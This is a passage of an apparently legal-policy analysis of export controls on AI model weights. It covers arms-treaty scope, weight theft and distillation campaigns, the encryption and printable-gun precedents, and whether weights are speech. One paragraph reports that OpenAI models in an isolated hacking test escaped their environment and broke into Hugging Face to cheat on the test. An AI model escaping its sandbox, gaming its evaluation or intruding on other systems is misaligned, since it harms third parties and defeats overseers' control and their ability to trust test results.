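Soon after the treaty was adopted, Bolton and Zwijnenburg, writing for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warned that states or manufacturers might claim the text had loopholes for digital and robotic weapons. In the 2021 survey, most respondents found the treaty's list of weapons clear enough, but some thought it outdated because of developments such as uncrewed vehicles and AI in weapons. Members have been able to propose amendments since December 2020, though none had done so by the end of 2021.

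*Scope of items & national control lists* (Holtom, 2025), a UNIDIR presentation to the working group in February 2025, covered the Register's changing categories and the handling of parts and components. At the group's March 2026 meeting, some delegations raised the challenges of AI and the blurring of civilian and military uses. Others replied that small arms and components were more pressing for many states. The chair, Colonel Philippe Lejeune of France, acknowledged that some delegations cared about dual-use technology but said that the treaty "applies to conventional arms".

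The Philippines brought a more specific proposal to the annual conference of members in August 2026. The Republic of the Philippines' *Proposed Language on Drones, Autonomous Drones, and Emerging Technologies* (2026) would have encouraged members to compare how they apply the treaty to drones, components and "enabling software and technologies". It also included an assurance that these discussions would not by themselves expand the treaty's categories. The proposal would not have settled whether the update or the separate weights are covered, but it would have put software on the agenda. The conference left this language out of its decisions. According to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), the conference asked the working group to continue discussing scope and national lists, and to consider whether an informal group would be useful.

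The treaty had 118 members, including China, when that conference opened. The United States, one of 25 signatories that have not ratified it, notified the UN in July 2019 that it does not intend to join. Türkiye, a leading exporter of armed drones, has also signed but not ratified the treaty. Varisco and colleagues named Russia, which had neither signed nor joined at the time, and the United States as top exporters outside the treaty.

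If the first company's drone runs an American model, the American developer might send the update directly from California to the foreign air force. No member state would then be exporting anything, so even the widest reading of Article 4 would not require an assessment. The State Department could still refuse a licence under the ITAR. SIPRI points out that all states, including those outside the treaty, have a duty under the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect for" humanitarian law, but that duty has no licensing procedure.

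## Copying, theft and distillation of weights

Export licensing works only if the person sending an item asks for permission, which a spy or an engineer taking a copy of a model to a new job does not do. Customs officers can open a crate of missile parts, but a thief can send a weights file over an ordinary internet connection. Even the owner may not notice, because the original stays in place.

### How quickly a model can leave

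Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and its developer stores each one in a single byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

A byte is 8 bits, and a one-gigabit connection, which many offices have, carries 10⁹ bits a second:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

Rounding the weights to half a byte each would halve the copying time and usually does little harm to the model. A thief could instead spread the copying over a month at about 3 megabits a second, roughly the traffic of one person watching a video.

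Thieves already move amounts of data as large as a model's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who took more than a terabyte of customer records from a technology company and put them on a public website to press for a ransom. Model weights would be transferred the same way.

Only the owner of model weights is well placed to notice their theft, because the owner knows which machines normally send large amounts of data. A government monitoring cross-border traffic would see encrypted data, much of it lawful, and could not tell a theft from a company's own encrypted backup to a foreign server.

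Proving later that a file is a stolen copy can also be difficult. Investigators usually compare files by their hashes, short codes calculated from the contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Rounding or fine-tuning a stolen model therefore makes this comparison fail, even if the thief was not trying to disguise it. Developers can prepare by training a model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, because those answers may survive such changes.

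### An engineer at Google

The best-known American prosecution over stolen AI technology concerned documents rather than model weights. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

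Google had a record of Ding's uploads but, according to the 2024 indictment, searched his network history only after learning that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of his own company. The main copying had ended about eight months earlier.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage charges because prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, in the words quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade-secret conviction stands, and MLex's *Former Google engineer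 Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three of the firm's affiliates. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers those who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. Ding's acquittal on the espionage charges did not prevent the sanctions, because the Act does not require proof that a foreign government benefited.

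With an export charge, prosecutors would also not have had to prove whom Ding meant to help. They would have had to prove that he wilfully sent controlled technology to China without a licence, or tried to. Such a charge would work for stolen weights only if exporting them required a licence. The weights of general-purpose American models now usually don't need one, so an engineer who took them to an ordinary company in Shanghai could be guilty of stealing a trade secret without breaking export law. Taking a missile seeker's weights there would be a serious crime under the ITAR.

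A licence rule would probably not have kept the files from Ding, since even ECCN 4E091 exempted American companies' permanent employees. Export law is more useful against an insider who passes on a login. Under the EAR, someone who gives out a password or decryption key, knowing that the recipient will get the technology that way, needs the same licence as for giving out the technology itself.

### Leaks and intrusions

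Model weights have leaked online. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model under a non-commercial licence, and within about a week someone posted them for anonymous download. In January 2024 a model belonging to the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy with rounded weights.

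Contract and copyright were the main remedies in these cases, and neither could get the copies back. A licence requirement would have changed little, since Meta and Mistral had chosen their recipients and the breach came afterwards. But it might have made the leak a crime. It is unclear under the EAR whether a leaked file counts as "published". The definition requires release "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and a leaker has no right to lift the owner's restrictions.

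Spies already target military AI software. Anthropic reports that a group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The group spent several days taking it apart and recovered the system's architecture, parts list, suppliers and details of an unannounced product. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Anthropic could follow the operation because the group ran much of it through Claude, Anthropic's AI service.

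Computer-crime and espionage laws cover stealing weights by hacking, though a state hacker in Russia is unlikely to be punished under either. An export licence requirement would not deter such hackers, but it could leave them fewer copies to steal, because companies that need permission to share their weights tend to share them with fewer people.

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 by OpenAI's own models, which were running with their safeguards off in an isolated test of their hacking skills. To cheat on the test, they escaped through OpenAI's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Uren's account mentions no stolen weights, but the episode shows how detailed logs help investigators. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Using AI agents, it took hours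 instead of days to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

Computer-crime law fits this case badly because it generally requires a person to enter a system intentionally, and OpenAI had not set out to attack anyone. Export law probably fits even worse, since one American company's software broke into another American company. If the models had copied weights to a server abroad, OpenAI might have faced strict civil liability, which requires no proof of intent, but officials would first have had to decide that OpenAI was the exporter.

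### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation needs no copy of the weights. A developer sends a strong model, the teacher, a large number of questions and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. If an answer consists of the tokens *t₁* to *tₙ*, training lowers the loss

*L* = − Σ log *p*(*tᵢ*)

where *p*(*tᵢ*) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, having seen the question and the answer so far. The student's weights end up as different numbers, often in a different architecture, so comparing the two files would not reveal the connection.

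Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but American laboratories object when rivals covertly distil theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. In June Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba, and according to Lawfare it counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In a September report Anthropic raised the figure to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and said that seven China-based laboratories had run such campaigns since February.

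The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added. The daily averages are easier to compare:

28.8 million ÷ 45 days = 640,000 a day

151 million ÷ 92 days ≈ 1.6 million a day

Either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 850 per account, far more than one person types.

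Anthropic says Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning is valuable because a student model can learn the steps as well as the result. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. This is reasonably good evidence of a coordinated campaign. Attributing it to a particular company is harder because the accounts ran through resellers and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in the same pools. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, but it holds the logs and is the injured party.

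Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is a common technique, but that does not answer the claim about false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic is open to a related criticism over its own training data, because it paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

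The White House joined in that July, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation. Moonshot had just announced a strong new model, Kimi K3. Uren doubts that distillation explains Kimi K3's quality and cites Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who thought the same. Ball's view deserves some weight because his employer would gain from the opposite conclusion.

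Some evidence suggests that blocking distillation slows a laboratory down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A single anonymous source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards at the American companies. The model had not finished training, and other causes are possible.

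### Which law covers distillation

The clearest breach is of contract, because Anthropic's terms forbid this use and exclude customers in China. Suing a company in Hangzhou over terms that a reseller accepted under a false name would be harder. Fraud and computer-crime laws cover the stolen cards and access keys, but they apply mostly to the resellers. A trade-secret claim is weaker for the model's answers, which the provider sells to the public, than for reasoning that the provider tries to hide.

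Export law applies least to distillation, because the weights do not move and most answers about programming are not controlled technology. The 2025 rule on weights did not restrict hosted access, and its limits on outgoing data would not have helped much. If answers averaged a thousand words, or about 6 kilobytes, 151 million of them would fill 0.9 terabytes, nearly as much as the trillion-parameter file. A provider can block a bulk transfer of weights, but it has to send out text to serve its customers.

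The 2025 rule's provision on generated data could have added the teacher model's training operations to the student model's total. A heavily distilled Chinese model trained on American chips might therefore have crossed the threshold and come under US jurisdiction. However, most distillation probably stays under the provision's 10 per cent limit. The developer could also have avoided the rule by publishing the weights, as Chinese laboratories often do.

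A licence requirement for Chinese users, like the one in the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, would have forbidden what the terms of service already forbade, and users can evade both with false identities. The requirement would add criminal penalties for American resellers, but it might also make the deceived provider liable as the exporter.

### The Entity List

BIS could put an accused laboratory on the Entity List, as officials had considered doing with DeepSeek before the accusations of 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026),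 accused Washington of abusing the list to suppress Chinese companies. 齐 (2026), in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*, a Chinese-language account of the same Reuters reporting, adds that by June the United States had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the Moonshot accusation in July by saying that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". No listing for distillation seems to have followed. In mid-November a student journal article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), still urged the government to list the laboratories and Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

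Adding a company to the Entity List would do less about distillation than supporters suggest. A listing requires a licence for items subject to the EAR, such as chips and unpublished software, and a chat session probably doesn't count as one. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 and still released a new model in November 2026. The threat of a listing may work better than the listing itself, because banks, suppliers and foreign customers become wary of listed companies.

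The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define a distillation attack, distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers, and write voluntary standards against it (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor, Representative Pat Harrigan, says distilling costs 5 to 10 per cent of what American companies spend, but gives no source for the figure. The bill would create no penalties, but an agreed definition would make later penalties easier to apply.

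### What authorities can do

The EAR require exporters to keep transaction records for five years and show them to BIS on request. Auditors can use these records to check whether a company classified its model and licensed its foreign transfers. The records are of little use against theft, because a thief leaves no contract or invoice. Logs of who opened, copied or sent the weights would be useful, but the EAR do not require the developer of a general-purpose model to keep them. Licence conditions could require such logs, as well as limits on outgoing data like those in the rescinded 2025 rule.

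BIS can fine a company without proving intent. The maximum for each violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which was set at $300,000 in 2018 and has since been raised for inflation. This formula suits machines, which have a price. If a developer mistakenly copies controlled weights to its own office in Shenzhen, there is no sale price to double, and the fixed sum is tiny compared with the cost of training the model.

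If strict liability means a laboratory can be fined when someone steals its weights, the laboratory has a reason to guard them better, but also a reason not to report the theft. The authorities need those reports, because they learned of nearly every loss described here from the victim or from a company that saw the traffic. BIS reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, which helps, but a rule that protected any laboratory with reasonable security from liability would help more.

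BIS is small for the work it already has. In fiscal year 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and a staff of several hundred to oversee exports from every industry the EAR cover. Its recent successes have mostly involved goods that agents can find and seize. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Investigators seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, but much of the hardware was already gone. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in a warehouse had relabelled chips with an invented brand name.

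BIS can act earlier through the Entity List, which requires no proof of a violation. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diverting advanced chips, and notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. The listing may therefore reduce Alibaba's computing power, but it does not affect the accounts through which, by Anthropic's count, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges.

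## Encryption code and printable-gun files: earlier controls on software put online

American export officials have twice tried to stop people from giving away their own files online, first encryption programs in the 1990s and then designs for plastic guns from 2013. Both disputes led regulators to narrow the exemption for published material, and both produced lawsuits over whether computer code is speech.

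### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. Until 1996 the State Department kept strong encryption on the Munitions List. Strength depends largely on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s officials readily approved exports of programs with 40-bit keys. A computer that tests a billion keys a second gets through all of those in about 18 minutes:

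2⁴⁰ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1,100 seconds

With 128-bit keys, the same computer would need about 10²² years.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program with 128-bit keys. Other people posted it online, and copies soon appeared abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, but this had no effect on the copies already in circulation. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

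In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read. Books sold to the public were in the public domain under the ITAR, so this one could be exported freely. The State Department had already treated a cryptography textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, the same way, but told the engineer Philip Karn that a diskette holding the textbook's source code was a munition. Karn sued. According to Camp's *Code as Speech*, the appeals court sent the case back because the law had changed, so it never ruled on the difference between paper and disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of a later PGP version and rebuilt the program from them.

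A modern model's weights are too large to print on paper. A page of 4,000 characters holds about 2,000 bytes if each byte takes two characters, so even a small model with 7 billion one-byte weights would fill 3.5 million pages.

### The Bernstein and Junger rulings

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 and later added the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, as a defendant. In 1997 a district judge held that the encryption licensing rules in the Export Administration Regulations were an invalid prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The judge barred Commerce from enforcing the rules, but that order was on hold during the appeal, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson's summary, *Ninth Circuit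 Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations*.

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. She gave no opinion on object code. The court rejected the licensing scheme because it lacked procedural safeguards. According to Internet Library, a digest of internet cases, officials had no firm time limit for deciding applications or appeals. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in the dissent, in which Judge Thomas Nelson called encryption source code a tool for building encryption machines.

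In September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew that opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The government then loosened the regulations, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to the district court without a new ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein also challenged the looser rules, but the district court dismissed that claim in 2003 because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, including those in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Judges can still borrow its reasoning, and Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, called it "illuminating".

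Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. The court said the code's practical function should be considered only when deciding whether a particular restriction is justified.

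The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains binding in the circuit's four states, but people often overstate Junger's victory. The judges did not strike down any regulation. In the closing passage, they required the district court first to examine the amended regulations and decide whether Junger could still challenge them as a whole.

In 2001 the Second Circuit, in New York, distinguished more sharply between what code tells people and what it makes a machine do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the defendant had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that programmers can use both source code and object code to share information. They still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because Congress had aimed the ban at the program's ability to unlock discs. A government defending a control on model weights would probably rely on this case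 more than any other.

### The exception for encryption

In November 1996, President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempted published software, so the move alone would have freed every encryption program on a public website from export controls. Clinton's order prevented this by controlling encryption software as a product, for its "functional capacity", regardless of any information it might contain.

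Commerce then excluded encryption software in electronic form from the exemption for published material, while leaving printed books exempt. It also defined "export" to include making encryption software available for download abroad, unless the person posting it took precautions such as checking the network address of each computer requesting a copy.

The government later relaxed these controls. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports criticism that they left innocent internet users abroad less secure and hurt American companies, with little evidence that they worked. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called, allowed people to post unrestricted source code without a licence if they told the government where to find it. Eleven years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed freely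 available mass-market programs in object code from the EAR. According to the official notice, quoted in Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), dropping jurisdiction would have no effect on export policy because anyone could already download these programs.

The exception for source code still exists. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes encryption source code posted online as outside the EAR once the developer emails a notice, and since 2021 BIS has required the email only for non-standard cryptography. An official who wanted to control weights could cite the exception as a precedent, but an opponent could respond that BIS quickly narrowed the notice requirement.

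### The Liberator files

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department told the company that the files might be technical data under the ITAR and asked it to remove them until DDTC had ruled. The company complied and applied for commodity jurisdiction rulings. About two years later DDTC decided that some of the files were technical data. Copies of the pistol files stayed on other websites throughout.

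Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the department was censoring speech. A district judge refused to suspend the controls during the case, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld that decision in 2016. The appeals court held that the government's interest in national security outweighed the company's temporary loss, partly because nobody could recall the files once they were online. It did not decide whether the files were speech.

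The government changed course in 2018 and settled. It agreed to let the company publish, to pay nearly $40,000 of its costs and to pursue a rule moving such files off the Munitions List. States led by Washington sued in Seattle, where Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the release on 31 July, the day before the company planned to publish. In November 2019 he cancelled the State Department's action. He found that the department had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and had not properly explained why files it had called dangerous were now harmless.

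In January 2020 the two departments published rules that moved most non-military firearms, and the files for making them, to the Commerce Department. By then BIS had heard the objection that its published exemption would free the gun files at once. It therefore added § 734.7(c), which denies the exemption to software or technology that meets all of these conditions:

- it is for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, on the Commerce Control List;
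- someone makes it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format;
- it is ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that can produce the item.

A drawing that someone must still convert into machine instructions appears to fall outside the clause, as does a printed manual. The states sued again and won an injunction that kept the files under the State Department. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions about which items to put on the Munitions List.

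### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

In November 2018 New Jersey used criminal law rather than export law to restrict printable-gun files. The state made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except a licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm or its parts. Defense Distributed argued that the law restricted its speech, and the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, rejected the claim on 12 February 2026.

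Krause held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected *Junger*'s musical comparison because a score is expressive every time someone plays it, while code can perform a task without expressing anything. Judges must consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a post on a law journal's website, calls this a new five-factor test.

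The complaint listed file formats without explaining what each file did or how people used it, and the company had turned down a chance to add the missing facts. The judges did not decide that gun files fail the test, and the outcome may have depended more on how the company pleaded its case than on the files themselves. A company defending its model weights would know to bring evidence from researchers who use them.

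In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear a case in which it had upheld New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, even without further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey had waived its right to reply, but the justices told it to respond by 26 October (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights website, notes that a single justice can prompt such a request and that it does not mean the court will take the case.

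### Writing a similar exception for weights

The published exemption is BIS's own regulation, and BIS can amend it without first asking for public comments. An exception for weights would resemble the gun clause but would not be enough by itself. Gun files need a licence because the Commerce Control List has entries for them, whereas the weights of general-purpose models are usually EAR99. BIS would also have to create a list entry or impose a licence requirement in some other way. ECCN 4E091 provided an entry but expressly excluded published weights, so BIS has not yet controlled them.

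The scope of a similar rule for model weights would be harder to draft than it was for guns. The gun clause distinguishes files that a printer can use from drawings that inform a reader. Almost every weights file is ready to load into a computer, so a test based on readiness would cover a student's spam filter as well as the strongest models. BIS would have to define the scope by the number of operations used in training, which has the faults described earlier, or by tests of what each model can do.

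Defense Distributed shows how a company might comply. Since 2020 it has offered its files through encrypted transfers and screened its visitors, turning away people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey. A website that hosts models could screen its visitors the same way. But open-weight developers want strangers to copy and adapt their models, and if one American reposted the file, people the website had turned away could get it.

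### Whether weights are speech

No American court has decided whether model weights are speech. The argument that they are starts with *Junger* and *Corley*. Researchers publish weights so that others can repeat their experiments, study how a model works and build on it. This is close to the use that persuaded Fletcher in *Bernstein*. If the First Amendment protects object code shared between programmers, it could also protect the numerical weights that researchers share.

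Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who later analysed the June 2026 order, disagrees. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), he regards weights mainly as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which people use to express ideas to one another. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about a California bill, develops the same view. No person writes the weights or can read them, and leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to make sense of one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive when someone means to convey a particular message and observers are likely to understand it, and a weights file seems to meet neither condition.

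Better tools for examining models only slightly weaken the point about reading. A researcher who finds the numbers that make a model recognise sarcasm has learned something about the model, as a geologist learns about a rock, but she has not received a message from the model's developer.

Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity, made out of expression, and so may themselves qualify as "pure speech". Developers also choose the training text and shape how the model answers, which resembles editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a website's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expressive. The comparison is weaker for weights, because a website's readers see how it arranges posts, but opening a weights file doesn't show which text the developer selected. It also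 does little to show that a model trained on infrared images for a missile seeker is speech.

Some writers argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output, rather than its weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide which answers a model may give. Salib, in the Washington University Law Review, argues instead that an answer without a human speaker is not protected speech, though the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak and listen, such as loudspeakers. Weights resemble these tools more than they resemble speech. Protection for tools can still defeat a law, as in 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

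The debate became most concrete after the June 2026 order. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions the lawyer Preston Byrne among those who claim that the First Amendment protects the models themselves. The essay answers that the government already regulates many things that are technically speech. That is true, but how far the government may go depends on the level of review courts apply.

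### How strictly a court would review a control

If weights are not speech at all, a court would uphold almost any reasonable export control. If they are partly expressive, or tools for expression, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the control serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden speech much more than necessary. If weights are pure speech, the court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the control is the least restrictive effective means of serving a compelling interest.

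If BIS required a licence to post the weights of any model that tests show can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the rule should survive intermediate scrutiny, because it depends on what the model enables people to do. A rule for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be more vulnerable to challenge because it would also cover harmless models, although the government need not choose the narrowest possible rule. Under strict scrutiny, even the biological-weapons rule could fail if an equally capable foreign model were already available for download, because the government would struggle to show that the rule prevented any harm.

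Calling the rule an export control would not remove the problem, because a ban on posting a file where foreigners can reach it usually keeps the file from Americans too, unless the host screens its visitors. The law on informational materials, which Legion LegalTech invoked against the June order, raises a separate question under sanctions statutes. Publishing a research paper that describes how to train the model is legally much safer than publishing the weights, since courts clearly treat scientific writing as speech.

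### Licensing with safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections, without waiting for the courts to decide.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and that a judge must be able to review the decision promptly. Courts have also required clear standards in other cases, so that officials cannot refuse a licence merely because they dislike the speaker.

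Today's export licensing would do badly against these requirements. BIS must resolve an application or pass it to the President within 90 days, but the President has no deadline. The Export Control Reform Act excludes the ordinary route for challenging an agency's decision in court, although exporters can still bring constitutional claims. An is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 can impose a licence requirement with no criteria for lifting it.

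A licensing rule built on Vagle's principle might require BIS to publish the capabilities it tests for and rule on a model within, say, 60 days. If BIS refused a license, it would have to defend the refusal before a judge, who could examine classified evidence in private. People who regard weights as machines could fairly object that these steps give exporters of dangerous software rights that exporters of missile parts lack. But the extra steps are better than losing the whole scheme, as nearly happened with the encryption rules in 1999.

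The hardest question is what should happen if BIS misses its deadline. Under *Freedman*'s logic, the developer should be free to publish, because delay silences a speaker. But a city can stop an unlawful film by prosecuting the cinema after a showing, while published weights stay in circulation, so BIS would argue that the model should be held back until a judge rules. A court that regarded weights as speech would probably allow this delay only for a short, fixed period.

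## Weights published for anyone to download

American courts have not had to decide whether weights are speech, partly because no US export rule requires developers to seek permission before posting a general-purpose model online. The EAR, the ITAR and the Wassenaar lists each exempt material that is already public, but the exemptions differ, so an upload allowed under one set of rules can violate another.

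### Three versions of the exemption

Under § 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The exemption covers both, so it doesn't matter which of the two a weights file is. Weights qualify if anyone may download them and pass them on, but probably not if the developer approves each applicant, as Meta did for its first LLaMA.

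Many open-weight models come with terms that forbid certain uses. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models as automatically published. That is probably right where the terms let users share the file, because a ban on military use still leaves people free to distribute the model. A term that forbade passing the file to people in certain countries would restrict dissemination, and the model could lose its exemption.

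The EAR exemption also covers some sharing before release. A researcher may send algorithms or "some other representation of knowledge" to foreign co-authors or reviewers if she intends to make them public once a journal accepts the work. Weights arguably fit that phrase. A company that sent unreleased weights to a foreign customer and called it peer review would not qualify, because it would lack the intent to publish them.

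Wassenaar's public-domain note uses nearly the same test as the EAR, and adds that copyright restrictions do not remove an item from the public domain. For software, however, this exemption and the retail exemption apply only under the dual-use rules. On the munitions list, ML22 exempts technology in the public domain, but ML21 has no matching exemption for software. The published weights of a missile seeker's model could therefore be exempt if classified as technology but controlled if classified as software.

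The ITAR version of the exemption is the narrowest because it lists fixed channels for release and requires government approval for any other. According to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, a conference counts only if it is in the United States. The exemption covers public-domain "information", but the definition of technical data that CustomsMobile reproduces lists software separately, so one could argue that the exemption covers no software.

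Some compliance offices read the ITAR's list of public-domain sources broadly. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites without access controls, which the regulation does not mention. A developer would be unwise to rely on this, since the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down gun files that anyone could open. In 2015 the department proposed a definition that mentioned the internet but denied public-domain status to anything posted without permission. The current text still does not settle whether posting something on an open website puts it in the public domain.

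### Publishing a military fine-tune

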